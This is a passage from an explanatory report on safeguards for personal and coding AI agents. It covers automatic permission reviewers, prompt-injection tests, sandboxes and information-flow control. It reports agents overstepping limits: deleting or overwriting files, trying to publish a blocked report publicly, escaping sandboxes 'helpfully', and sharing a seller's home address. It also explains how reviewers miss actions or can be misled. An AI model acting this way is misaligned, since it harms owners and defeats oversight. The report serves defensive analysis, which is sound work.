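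Overwriting made up 44% of the cases, deletion 39%, and leaks of passwords and other secrets the remaining 17%. An overwritten file doesn't normally go to the trash, and it keeps its name and place in the folder. A household owner might open it months later and find a placeholder instead of her document, and by then her backup may contain the placeholder too.

A backup also has to be somewhere the agent can't reach. Version control often stores its history in an ordinary folder beside the files, and Zhong and colleagues point out that an agent can delete or overwrite that folder too. They built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user accepts them, and it kept hidden damage reversible in all 11 test tasks. Such a system can't take back a sent email or a password leaked to an attacker.

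Asking the agent to repair its own damage is risky. One coding agent corrupted a settings file during an installation, then deleted the file along with all the server settings and access tokens in it. Another removed an entire set of programming tools while trying to fix one missing file. Muse's apology to the buyer was another message it sent in Robb's name before he knew about the problem.

### Errors that memory carries forward

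An owner may repair the damage but leave its cause in the agent's memory. Typically, the agent saves notes during one session, and the software adds the relevant ones to the model's context in a later session. The model then treats them as background knowledge. Unless the software records where each note came from, the model can't reliably tell whether it contains the owner's words, a guess from last month or something a stranger wrote.

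Suppose the agent that moved the dentist appointment also saved a note that medical appointments are flexible. The owner moves the appointment back and thinks the matter is settled, but the note is still there, so the agent moves the next check-up that clashes with a meeting. If the note affects one decision a day and she reviews the log every Sunday, it could cause seven mistakes before she can spot the pattern.

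Planted text can work in the same way. For example, a stranger might send an email in March saying that the owner's plumber has new bank details. The agent saves the account number, and the owner deletes the email as junk. In May a genuine invoice arrives from the plumber, and the agent prepares a payment to the stranger's account. Nothing in that day's mail looks suspicious, because the false details arrived two months earlier. The approval prompt would show a familiar name and the correct amount, so the owner could catch the fraud only by noticing the wrong account number.

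Compaction can remove a protective instruction from the conversation while leaving a harmful note in long-term memory. The file-damage reports can't show how often memory carries an error forward, because Zhong and colleagues didn't sort the reports by whether the cause was in an earlier session.

To correct such an error, the owner has to find the note and remove it. Muse lets her delete her message history and other information, according to Grantham-Philips, but deleting a conversation may not remove what the agent concluded from it. If she can't find the faulty note, she could erase the whole memory, but she would then have to give the agent her preferences and any warnings again.

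## Can an automatic reviewer take the owner's place?

An automatic reviewer doesn't tire after 50 requests, and it can check actions while the owner is asleep. Muse's Sentinel is one example, but auto mode in Claude Code is the best documented. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the company launched it as a preview in March and opened it to all Claude Code users on 10 July. By December, ordinary terminal sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

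### How auto mode decides

Most actions never reach the reviewer. Claude Code allows tools that only read or search, and any action the user's narrow rules permit, such as running a particular test. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder, because programmers can inspect and reverse those edits with version control. The reviewer handles the rest, including typed commands, web requests, connected apps and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

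A separate detection program scans the web pages and files the agent opens for signs of prompt injection. If it finds any, it adds a warning to distrust the content and return to what the user asked for, but the agent still receives the suspicious text.

The reviewer works in up to two stages. It first decides quickly whether to allow or block an action, under instructions to block when in doubt. Most actions pass at this stage. If the first decision is to block, the model reviews the same material again, reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision. This slower stage is meant to clear false alarms, and running it only on flagged actions saves computation.

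The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but neither the agent's explanations nor the results of its calls. Anthropic left out the explanations because an agent might write something persuasive, such as "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier". Leaving out the results keeps planted text away from the reviewer. Anthropic's engineers also tested other combinations, and the reviewer did worse on overeager actions when they included the explanations and results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest overeager actions but also blocked things that users had plainly requested.

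The drawback of this design is that the reviewer can't determine where a detail came from. If the agent wants to cancel job "abc123" and the user never named that job, the agent may have looked the ID up or invented it. Anthropic's later documentation describes a partial remedy for deletions. When a command would delete a whole folder whose name the reviewer can't see, the reviewer blocks it until the user or the agent spells out the exact location.

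The reviewer's instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block by default, such as destroying data, sending it outside the project or switching off logs. They also treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "can we fix this?" does not count as permission. In one case at Anthropic, Claude Code failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The reviewer blocked the attempt, and Claude Code asked the user what to do next.

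A user can also set a limit in the chat, such as "don't push", and the reviewer blocks actions that would break it until the user lifts it. But the reviewer rereads the conversation at each check, so the limit is lost if compaction removes the message that set it. A reviewer of this kind might have lost Summer Yue's instruction to wait when her agent did. Anthropic recommends an enforced "deny" rule for any limit that must hold.

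After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person. In March, Anthropic wrote that Claude Code ended a run at either limit if nobody was there to ask. According to the later documentation, the agent keeps working without taking the blocked action, which gives an unattended agent more chances to find an approach the reviewer allows.

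### The March results

Anthropic tested the reviewer on real actions taken by its employees' agents and on artificial attempts to leak data. The table compares the quick check alone with the full process.

| Test | Measure | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions | False alarm rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Miss rate | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial data leaks | Miss rate | 1.8% | 5.7% |

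The slower stage cut the false alarms from about 850 to 40, but it also let through more than twice as many of the overeager actions. That may be a fair trade for a programmer whose agent runs hundreds of commands a day, but an owner whose agent needs 20 checks a day might choose differently. If the same rates applied to her agent, the quick check alone would stop a harmless action once or twice a day, and the full process would do so about once every 12 days.

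Even with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, most blocks may be mistaken. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. The full process would stop about eight of them, along with 40 harmless ones. A mistaken block does little harm when the agent can find another way, but an owner who reviews the blocked actions would see mostly false alarms and might soon stop reading them.

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because those actions came from agents that were really trying to help. It amounts to about nine of the 52 cases, so one more or one fewer would move it by two percentage points. In each case, an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The test therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the reviewer's miss rate on those could be quite different. The reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time and has since moved to Sonnet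 5, but the August results don't include a repeat of this test.

### Recognising the danger but misjudging consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic's engineers examined, the reviewer had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. One user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code), and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the history of the shared copy. In other cases, it treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as approval for the new one. The engineers tried rewording the instructions, but every fix they found did more harm than good.

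In the Marketplace sale, somebody also had to decide whether Matt Robb's permission to reply covered giving out his home address. A reviewer can judge this only from his messages, and people rarely say what they don't want.

Anthropic has since put sending code or secrets to an outside destination in a category that the reviewer should never approve, even if the user asks. A user who wants to do it has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. This rule suits actions that are almost always wrong, but it would not work for email, where sending information to other people is often the whole task.

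The engineers concluded in March that auto mode was a big improvement for people who had switched the prompts off, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who read every request carefully. They wrote that it was "not a drop-in replacement" for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

### The August comparison with human approval

By August, Anthropic made the stronger claim that auto mode had matched or beaten manual review on every measure tested. One measure came from the study in which 1,053 testers each saw a dangerous command. The automatic reviewer blocked 937 of those commands (89%), and its catch rate did not change with session length. The published figures also show how often automatic and manual review agreed.

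| | Reviewer blocked the command | Reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both the reviewer and a tester, 943 commands, or 89.6%, would have been stopped. Adding a person to the reviewer would have raised the share stopped by about half a percentage point. The testers caught little of what the reviewer missed, refusing only 5% of the commands it allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

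The 89% comes without a false alarm rate, as does the testers' catch rate. The commands were also clearly dangerous and presumably had little to do with what the tester had asked for, so the reviewer seldom had to judge whether the tester had consented, which was its main weakness in March. The study is good evidence that a model recognises an alarming command more reliably than a person clicking through prompts. It is much weaker evidence that a model would catch a sensible-looking action that goes slightly too far.

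Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from users who had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. The model graded 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was lower in auto mode at every level of severity.

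These sessions were not assigned at random. Auto mode was not yet generally available, so its users had chosen to try a new feature and may have differed from other users. Anthropic had also advised people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes themselves. Those who followed that advice would have left the riskiest work in the manual group, making manual approval look worse than it is. Auto mode sessions may also have been longer, giving the agent more opportunities to do harm, which would make auto mode look worse than it is.

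The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind it flagged. As a hypothetical example consistent with the published figures, suppose there were 1,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 in auto mode. The published percentages would then give about six harmful sessions with manual approval and seven in auto mode, so auto mode's advantage would disappear.

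### Tests by outside companies

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic improved the reviewer, mainly by telling it more about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

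The unseen attacks make this test valuable because they suggest that the changes did more than fix known weaknesses. The 7% miss rate also includes attacks that Anthropic had studied, so the rate for new ones may be somewhat higher. Anthropic warns that the attacks were deliberately malicious and that 7% is not the miss rate in everyday use. It gives no false alarm rate for the improved reviewer. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, found that about 10% of its sessions contained a block, but nobody has reported how many blocks were justified.

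Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection. Its testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, with attacks that could have led to fraud or data theft outside the test. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But even without a reviewer, only 0.09% of attacks on the same models succeeded, fewer than one in 720, so the test could show very little about what the reviewer added.

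The attackers had also developed their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. This kept the test fair between the newer models, since none of them had faced the attacks before, but a determined attacker would adapt to the model and reviewer in use. Willison worries more about prompt injection than about accidental damage, and would like to believe that Anthropic has solved it for Claude Code. He had predicted a security disaster involving coding agents for 2026 and hoped to be proved wrong.

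The effect was larger in a rival product, OpenAI's Codex. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03% of attempts (137 attacks) when Codex had full access to the computer, and in 5.83% (42 attacks) under Codex's own automatic reviewer. Codex also confines the agent more tightly in the reviewed mode, so the drop can't all be attributed to the reviewer. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection and left out the protections in each company's browser extension. OpenAI had also released a new version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

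### How OpenAI's reviewer differs

OpenAI released Auto-review, its automatic reviewer for the Codex agent, in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox that restricts which files it can change and whether it can use the internet. Auto-review considers only requests to go beyond those limits. OpenAI's paper *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with 10,000 actions. The agent carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. With manual approval, the user would have had to review all 720 requests.

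Unlike Anthropic's reviewer, OpenAI's receives the results of tool calls and the agent's visible messages, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. It does not receive the agent's hidden reasoning, but it can look up missing information. It can therefore better check where a job number came from, but it is also exposed to planted text and the agent's own account. Anthropic found that more information made its reviewer worse, at least on overeager actions. Nobody has published a direct comparison of the two designs.

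| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most actions other than reading and editing project files | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| What it sees | User's messages and tool calls | Also tool results and the agent's visible messages |
| When it gives up | 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, then prompts return | 3 denials in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, then the agent stops |
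| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real ones | 9.7% of artificial ones |

The miss rates don't show that OpenAI's reviewer is better, because Anthropic's reviewer also had a much lower miss rate on artificial cases than on real ones. Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review denied 99.3% of artificial prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. The figure fell to 90.2% when they added attempts to delete or tamper with data, although they often agreed with the reviewer that the cases it allowed weren't serious.

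They also say that Auto-review never sees actions inside the sandbox, and that a model hiding its intentions could make a request that looks harmless. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. Outside researchers have found failures in AI reviewers too, and Michael and Roesner describe such safeguards as vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

### From programmers to everyone else

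In October, Anthropic extended auto mode to most Claude apps, which brought in many people who had never used a coding agent. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) record that Claude had already been able to run scheduled tasks with none of the user's devices online since July, and that it could send email and change calendars through Microsoft 365 where an administrator allowed it. The company also opened a preview of Duet, its proactive agent, in October, and in November it began letting people in the US link their bank accounts to ask Claude about their money.

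The October announcement says that Anthropic used its findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but that the published data are specific to Claude Code. Those results may not apply to a household. Claude Code can leave edits to project files unreviewed because of version control, which few households have. A programmer's project also has a clear boundary, and sending data across it is suspicious, but an owner's data crosses such a boundary whenever she emails anyone.

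The reviewer's limited view could also matter more. If the apps use the same design as Claude Code, the reviewer would receive a payment instruction with the plumber's name and an account number, but not the email the number came from, so it couldn't tell whether the number came from the plumber's invoice or a stranger's message. Anthropic hasn't said whether the reviewer in its other apps works this way.

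Permissions the owner granted earlier can also exempt an action from review. According to Anthropic, Cowork's reviewer doesn't screen tools in connected apps that the owner has set to "Always allow", unless the app marks the tool as destructive. An owner who once clicked "Always allow" for sending messages could therefore wrongly believe that the reviewer was checking them. Cowork does always ask before it permanently deletes files. Claude Code, by contrast, suspends the broadest permissions while auto mode is on.

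Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* covers the company's browser extension, whose Cowork panel starts in auto mode. When the work involves money, messages sent in their name or important files, it advises people either to "stay close" or to approve each action. But people want a personal agent mostly for these kinds of work, and they can't stay close to an agent that works overnight. In every mode, the extension needs permission before it enters sensitive information on a website, and it refuses some tasks altogether, including purchases.

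### Objections to replacing the person

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but notes that it still missed 11% of the testers' dangerous commands. He would rather find productive ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. An agent that was never given a password can't leak it, for example. A reviewer leaves the agent's access in place, so any dangerous command it misses can do as much damage as if there were no reviewer.

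Useful work often needs the dangerous access. Anthropic describes isolation as safe but laborious, because somebody has to configure each new ability and anything that needs the internet breaks the isolation. But isolation can be partial, as in OpenAI's combination of a sandbox and a reviewer. OpenAI advises users who get too many reviews to adjust the sandbox so that it covers their routine work, and to avoid broad exceptions. An owner following this approach would remove the bank connection from an agent that only manages her calendar, and rely on the reviewer for the access that remains.

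Michael and Roesner object that people lose transparency and control when an AI reviewer makes permission decisions. The agents they tested tended to offer either a stream of prompts or an AI reviewer that the user could barely see or adjust. They argue that any system with such a reviewer must tell people when and how a model is making permission decisions. They also note that users can freely switch off Claude Code's auto mode, but not the unannounced review they found in the Claude chatbot.

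Anthropic can answer part of this objection. Claude Code notifies the user when the reviewer blocks an action and keeps a list of blocked actions that the user can approve. Users can also print the reviewer's default rules and add their own. But according to the documentation, the stated reason for a block in most sessions is now just "Blocked by classifier". OpenAI's reviewer, by contrast, gives the agent its reasoning and works from a published policy. A list of blocked actions also can't show an owner what the reviewer wrongly allowed. To find that, she would have to search the full log, which is the work she wanted the reviewer to spare her.

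Mitchell and colleagues raise a broader objection. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they recommend automatic checks as a supplement to human review, for properties that don't require judgement. Deciding whether an owner agreed to something does require judgement. They also argue that people's adaptation to search engines doesn't show they will adapt to agents, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person is expected to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. They agree that better tools would help, but doubt that explanations can be enough for someone who has stopped paying attention.

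The tester study counts against this position, because the people in it added almost nothing to what the reviewer did. Mitchell and colleagues could fairly respond that a bare prompt in the middle of other work is a poor test of what people can do. They suggest letting the agent finish a unit of work before a person reviews the whole, and planting known errors to check whether the overseer is still alert. Anthropic's study was in effect a test with planted errors, and most of the testers failed it. Hossain and colleagues found that a better display improved people's decisions, but no experiment has compared well-supported owners with an automatic reviewer on the same errands.

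A reviewer also changes the decisions left to the owner. She may hear nothing for a month, until the reviewer blocks the agent three times in a row and she gets a request about a task she hasn't been following. Yan's participants approved nearly half of the overreach referred to them, even though they had supervised the assistant throughout. Mitchell and colleagues warn that a careless approval can do further harm if developers treat it as a sign of success and train later systems on it, since those systems could learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve without checking.

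## Which safeguards must work even if the owner does nothing?

A safeguard is built in if it protects an owner who takes no precautions. She changes no settings, reads no logs and approves every prompt, choosing "always allow" over "allow once" when both are offered. She has connected her accounts, because the agent would be useless otherwise.

Approval prompts don't work if the owner does nothing, because they require her to decide. An automatic reviewer does, but only when it blocks an action itself instead of leaving the decision to her. Safeguards that rely on the owner can still be worth having, but their value depends on how much attention she can spare that day.

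### Why ask this of developers?

The argument for built-in safeguards is that developers know more about the risks than owners do, can reduce them more easily, and make choices that apply to every user.

A flaw in Muse's Mac app shows how little an owner may know. *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) reports that the security researcher Patrick Wardle disclosed a way for malware already on a Mac to capture the token that controls the owner's Muse. The malware only had to change an undocumented setting, which an owner could hardly have known to protect. Developers can miss such flaws too, as they did here, but they receive reports from researchers and see failures from many users. They know much less about personal matters, such as whether an email comes from a cousin or a stranger.

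Meta fixed the flaw within a day by removing the setting from the app. If a million owners had each spent five minutes changing the setting themselves, it would have taken them about 83,000 hours in total. Other protections take developers far longer. Paul reports that Meta put off Muse's release in April to make it more secure, and it launched in September. Vishal Shah, a Meta vice president, said the extra work had brought the product up to the "minimum bar" for release. A company that loses money while it waits has a reason to do no more than that minimum. OpenClaw's developers have a different problem, because they can't choose the computer their software runs on.

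A developer's default covers people who never open the settings, but the developer's mistakes affect them too. Koebler (2026) reports in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* that a flaw in Muse's isolation could have let a user into sensitive internal Meta databases. A default can also suit some people and not others. Michael and Roesner imagine a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule would obstruct someone who books through a specialist travel service and be too loose for someone who never wants those details shared.

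The premises therefore strongly support built-in protection against harms that almost nobody wants, such as a stolen password or an intruder in the agent's control page. They support it much less strongly where the right answer depends on the owner's preferences or on facts only she knows.

### Limits on the machine, passwords and payments

An isolated machine gives the agent its own files, programs and network connection. It is often a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on a real one. If the agent wipes it, the files on the owner's laptop survive. Her connected accounts remain exposed, because an agent with access to a mailbox can empty it from any computer. Docker's *Security model* describes a similar gap, in which the agent can still use some connected tools that run on the user's own computer, outside the isolated machine.

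Isolation also has to hold when the agent tries to get around it and when the owner approves every request. Anthropic has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to complete a task. Zhong and colleagues compared six coding agents, and none had a sandbox for typed commands that would pass the do-nothing test. Three left it off unless the user switched it on, and one had none. The other two used it by default but could offer to rerun a failed command outside it. If the owner approved every prompt, the command would run outside the sandbox the first time this happened.

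Software can also let an agent use an account without seeing the password. In the setup described in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the agent sends its request to a proxy outside its environment, which adds the secret key and forwards it. The agent can't reveal the key, even if planted text tells it to, because it never has the key.

An owner needs two protections, one that keeps the credential out of the agent's reach and one that narrows what the credential allows. NVIDIA argues that the first creates a stronger boundary. That is true of theft, but an agent can misuse an account without seeing its password. Summer Yue's agent could have deleted just as many emails through a proxy that hid the password, though not with a read-only login. Narrowing is harder to build in because people want their agents to do different things.

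One-time card numbers apply the same idea to payments. The payments service Link generates a new number for Muse to use, so a number stolen from a shop no longer works. The agent can still buy the wrong thing, then get another number and buy something else. A spending limit caps the loss from these purchases. If the developer sets it at $100 a week, an owner who checks her bank statement once a month will have lost about $400 at most, however many purchases she approved. The limit works without her attention only if she can't raise it by approving another prompt.

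### Control over data and software

Checks on outgoing data look for passwords, private files or suspicious destinations before anything leaves the agent's machine. They work without the owner's help only if they block a leak outright. If they ask her whether to continue, she will tend to say yes, and the data will leave anyway.

A closed network is a simpler safeguard. CrowdStrike's *Secure Agent Harness Execution* describes a default that blocks all outgoing connections except those to the few destinations the agent needs. This suits a company agent with one job, but the owner of a household agent that compares prices can't list in advance every shop it will visit. Letting the agent read any site while forbidding uploads would leave a gap, because it could leak an account number by opening a page whose web address contains that number.

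OpenAI offers a stricter network setting called Lockdown Mode, which Willison covered in June 2026. It limits outgoing requests to prevent the last step of a data theft, although planted text can still reach ChatGPT and influence it. Lockdown Mode has to be switched on, so it doesn't protect an owner who does nothing. A closed default for incoming connections is easier to provide, and OpenClaw has one on an ordinary computer, but not with Docker.

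Automatic updates protect owners who ignore security news. When the agent runs in a company's cloud, the company can update it, but a fix to an app still has to reach the owner's device. Automatic updates also require trust, since a faulty or malicious update would spread just as quickly.

Vetting protects an owner who does nothing when the developer checks add-ons before anyone can install them. OpenClaw now blocks add-ons that fail its scan unless the owner types an override command, which this owner never would. The protection would disappear if her agent could type the command. Vetting a store also misses software that the agent creates itself. Muse, for example, can write its own connectors to services that Meta hasn't covered, according to *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026).

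### Expiry dates, delays and undo

Permissions that expire help protect against access the owner has forgotten. Suppose an owner connects her bank account for one tax return and never mentions it again. If the permission ends after a month, an attacker who takes over the agent months later can't use it. But if the agent asks to renew the permission, an inattentive owner will agree without checking, so expiry only protects accounts that the agent has stopped asking for.

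A delay before an irreversible action helps her even less. If a payment to a new recipient waits 24 hours and she doesn't read the notice, the money still goes out a day later. The delay helps only if another person or program uses it, for example to check the recipient against new fraud reports.

An owner normally has to notice damage before it can be undone, but an agent can sometimes repair it without her. YoloFS, a file system built by Zhong and colleagues, records what each command changed and lets the agent return to an earlier state. In eight of the 11 test tasks, agents noticed the hidden damage and reversed it. In the other three, the harmful changes seemed to fit the task, so they remained until the user's final review, where an owner who approves everything would have accepted them. With YoloFS, agents completed 99% of 112 routine tasks, the same share as without it, and needed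 less input from the user.

The table applies the test to each safeguard. The drawbacks listed are judgements, because few of these safeguards have figures as good as those for YoloFS.

| Safeguard | Does it protect the do-nothing owner? | What it stops | What it leaves open | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated machine | Yes, if no prompt can lift it | Damage to her own computer | Connected accounts | The agent can't use her local files and programs |
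| Hidden credentials | Yes | Theft of passwords and keys | Misuse of the account | Each service needs a suitable connection |
| One-time card numbers | Yes | Reuse of a stolen number | Unwanted purchases | Awkward for subscriptions |
| Spending limit | Yes, if a prompt can't raise it | Large total losses | Small bad purchases | Holds up large purchases that she wants |
| Checks on outgoing data | Only where they block outright | Leaks that look like leaks | Leaks that resemble normal messages | False alarms |
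| Closed network | Yes, if it is the default | Intruders and uploads to unlisted sites | Leaks through permitted sites | Little free browsing, harder remote access |
| Automatic updates | Yes | Attacks on flaws with a known fix | Flaws nobody has reported | Occasional faults and unwanted changes |
| Vetted add-ons | Yes, if the agent can't override the check | Add-ons that scanners recognise as harmful | Harm that appears only in use | Fewer add-ons, available later |
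| Expiring permissions | Only for access the agent stops requesting | Use of forgotten access | Renewals that she approves | Repeated requests |
| Delay | No, unless someone else uses the time | Errors that a later check finds | Anything nobody checks | Slower errands and missed offers |
| Undo | Partly | File damage that the agent notices | Sent messages, leaks and unnoticed damage | Storage space and a final review |

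### Inside Muse's Secure VM

Meta designed Muse on the assumption that an attacker may already control the agent. Sheasha, a Meta vice president, describes Muse's Secure VM as two isolated areas on one virtual machine. One area, called the runtime cell, contains the agent, its tools and the owner's working files. More sensitive data and the safety services are outside the cell.

The cell has its own file system and network connection, and programs inside it can't make certain requests to the machine's operating system. Administrator rights inside the cell don't extend outside it. This isolation matters because Muse can build its own tools and edit itself, so an agent under an attacker's influence might alter any check running in the same cell.

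To send an email, Muse prepares the request inside the cell without seeing the real login. Mathrubhumi reports that it works with "surrogate tokens", stand-ins that are useless to a thief. The request then has to pass Sentinel, which runs on the same machine but outside Muse's control. Sentinel lets the email through if one of the owner's permissions covers it and otherwise asks her, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026). Axios reports that Sentinel can also block an action outright. Other models check the text entering and leaving Muse's main model for signs of prompt injection.

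The isolation, the hidden logins and the compulsory route through Sentinel all work even if the owner does nothing. Sentinel's questions need the owner to answer them, so its value to a passive owner depends on how often it blocks an action instead of asking.

The evidence on how well the design works is mixed. Before the public could use Muse, Meta found and fixed the escape flaw that Koebler describes. But in the week of the launch, Paul saw an internal post about an agent that got around its guardrails and exposed a person's iCloud photos. The person had only asked it to identify toys in pictures from a child's birthday party. Meta now pays outsiders up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user, which suggests it expects some to succeed.

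Someone who steals the token that controls an agent can give it orders as if they were the owner, even if the agent is isolated. Wardle demonstrated this attack by hijacking a Muse session and using it to obtain the location of a linked iPhone.

The owner also has to trust Meta. According to SiliconANGLE, David Singleton of the Muse team told Wired that Meta could technically look inside people's machines, but that its policies forbid this. Meta announced a later version in which only the owner would hold the key.

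### Muse, Dots, Google's agent and OpenClaw

All three company products take over most of the isolation and maintenance that OpenClaw leaves to the owner.

| Agent | Where it runs | What protects a passive owner | What still depends on her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse | A virtual machine in Meta's cloud | Isolation, hidden logins, one-time cards, a check on all outgoing traffic | Approvals and standing permissions |
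| Dots | A separate cloud computer for each agent | Distance from her own files, maintenance by OpenAI | Which of more than 4,000 apps it can use |
| Google's Tasks, formerly Gemini Spark | Google's cloud | Distance from her own files, maintenance by Google | Schedules and the confirmation before "Buy" |
| OpenClaw | Her computer or a rented server | Local connections only on an ordinary installation, an automatic login token, a scan of add-ons | Updates, isolation and network settings with Docker |

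Companies describe their defences in different amounts of detail, so a shorter entry doesn't mean weaker protection. An agent that runs in the cloud may still be able to read the owner's passwords or send her data to any destination.

OpenClaw can isolate each session's tool calls in a separate container, but Sophos, a security company, reports that the owner has to turn this on. OpenClaw's documentation describes the isolation as "not a perfect security boundary", but one that limits the damage when the model "does something dumb". An owner who does nothing lacks this protection, which is now one of the larger gaps they face.

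### Why the design didn't stop the Marketplace visit

Most of Muse's protections were irrelevant to Matt Robb's keyboard sale. Nobody stole a password or broke into his machine, and the one-time cards didn't matter because he was selling. Only the check on outgoing messages could have stopped Muse from sending his address. But his "Allow Always" permission covered the reply containing the address, so Sentinel would have found a matching permission if it looked for one.

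Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) reports Robb's view that he had entered the address as the pickup location but had never agreed to share it with buyers. Buyers normally receive the pickup location, but usually after the seller has accepted an offer. Robb's permission had an unspoken condition about timing, which he had no way to specify in the setting.

A second approval prompt for the address would not protect an owner who does nothing. Meta could instead leave home addresses out of automatic replies, which would protect people who never think about whether to share theirs. An owner who wanted buyers to come to her door would have to send the address herself, which would take her a minute per sale.

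Muse's offer below Robb's minimum price would have been easier to prevent, because software can compare the offer with the minimum without a model judging what the seller meant.

### Fixed code instead of a model's judgement

A rule in fixed code always gives the same answer for the same facts, and persuasive wording in an email can't create an exception. Jaloza (2026), in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, describes how Microsoft took this approach with an agent that looks after cloud services, moving control from the model to the software around it. A price limit is simple to enforce this way, but a rule about personal data requires a record of where each piece of information came from.

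The coarsest safeguard limits the agent as a whole. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two*, from October 2025, lists three properties: reading text from untrusted sources, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. Under the rule, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of these in a session. A household agent that answers email has all three, so the rule would require supervision that its owner can't reliably give.

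A finer version lets the agent start with broad powers and removes some of them once it reads untrusted text. In *Read the web, lose the shell*, Alfred and Bob (2026) tested this on recorded work by a small firm's coding agents. After an agent had read something from the web, fixed code denied it about a dozen kinds of dangerous step, such as uploading data to an unknown site. The code blocked 31 of 32 planted attacks and none of 50 real actions. The firm's earlier rules blocked 6 of the attacks. Alfred and Bob had tuned the new rules on the same records, so the results would probably be worse elsewhere. The agents had also read untrusted text before 72% of their real actions. An agent that starts each run by opening the mail would have read untrusted text before nearly all of its actions, so a rule against sending messages afterwards would make it useless.

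Information-flow control attaches labels to individual pieces of data instead. One kind of label records who may receive the data, and another whether it came from a trusted source. When the agent combines several pieces, the result inherits the restrictions of all of them. If R(x) is the set of people who may receive x, then for a note made from a and b:

R(note) = R(a) ∩ R(b)

Suppose only the owner and her accountant may see her tax figures, and only she and the plumber may see their messages. Then only she may see a note that draws on both. If the agent tries to send the note to the plumber, the software blocks it, regardless of how the model interprets the request.

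Trust labels work similarly, since a result counts as trusted only if all its sources are. In the earlier example, a stranger's email planted false bank details for the plumber in the agent's memory. If the memory kept the "untrusted" label with the account number, a rule requiring trusted account details for payments would stop the transfer two months later.

Two research systems are based on this idea. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) describes one called CaMeL. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program for the task. A second model reads the untrusted text and extracts details such as a date, but can't use tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks the rules before each tool call. Instructions planted in the untrusted text can't add a step to the program, though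 they can still corrupt a value.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that lets the agent choose its steps as it goes. FIDES labels everything the agent has read and hides untrusted results from the planning model unless that model needs them. Before a tool call, fixed code checks the labels against the rules.

These safeguards make an agent less flexible. An owner might write, "Do whatever my landlord's email asks." CaMeL's first model can't plan the steps without reading the email, and letting the email choose them would defeat the protection. Labels can also be too strict. The note for the plumber might say only "Tuesday is fine", but if the agent consulted the tax figures while writing it, the software still blocks it. Hossain and colleagues chose the same caution for their monitor, which records every source of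 a file, even those from which nothing was copied.

The plumber's genuine invoice is harder to handle, because it also arrives by email from outside. Fixed code can detect that an account number came from an email, but not whether the email is fraudulent, so a strict rule would block the real number along with the false one until somebody confirmed it.

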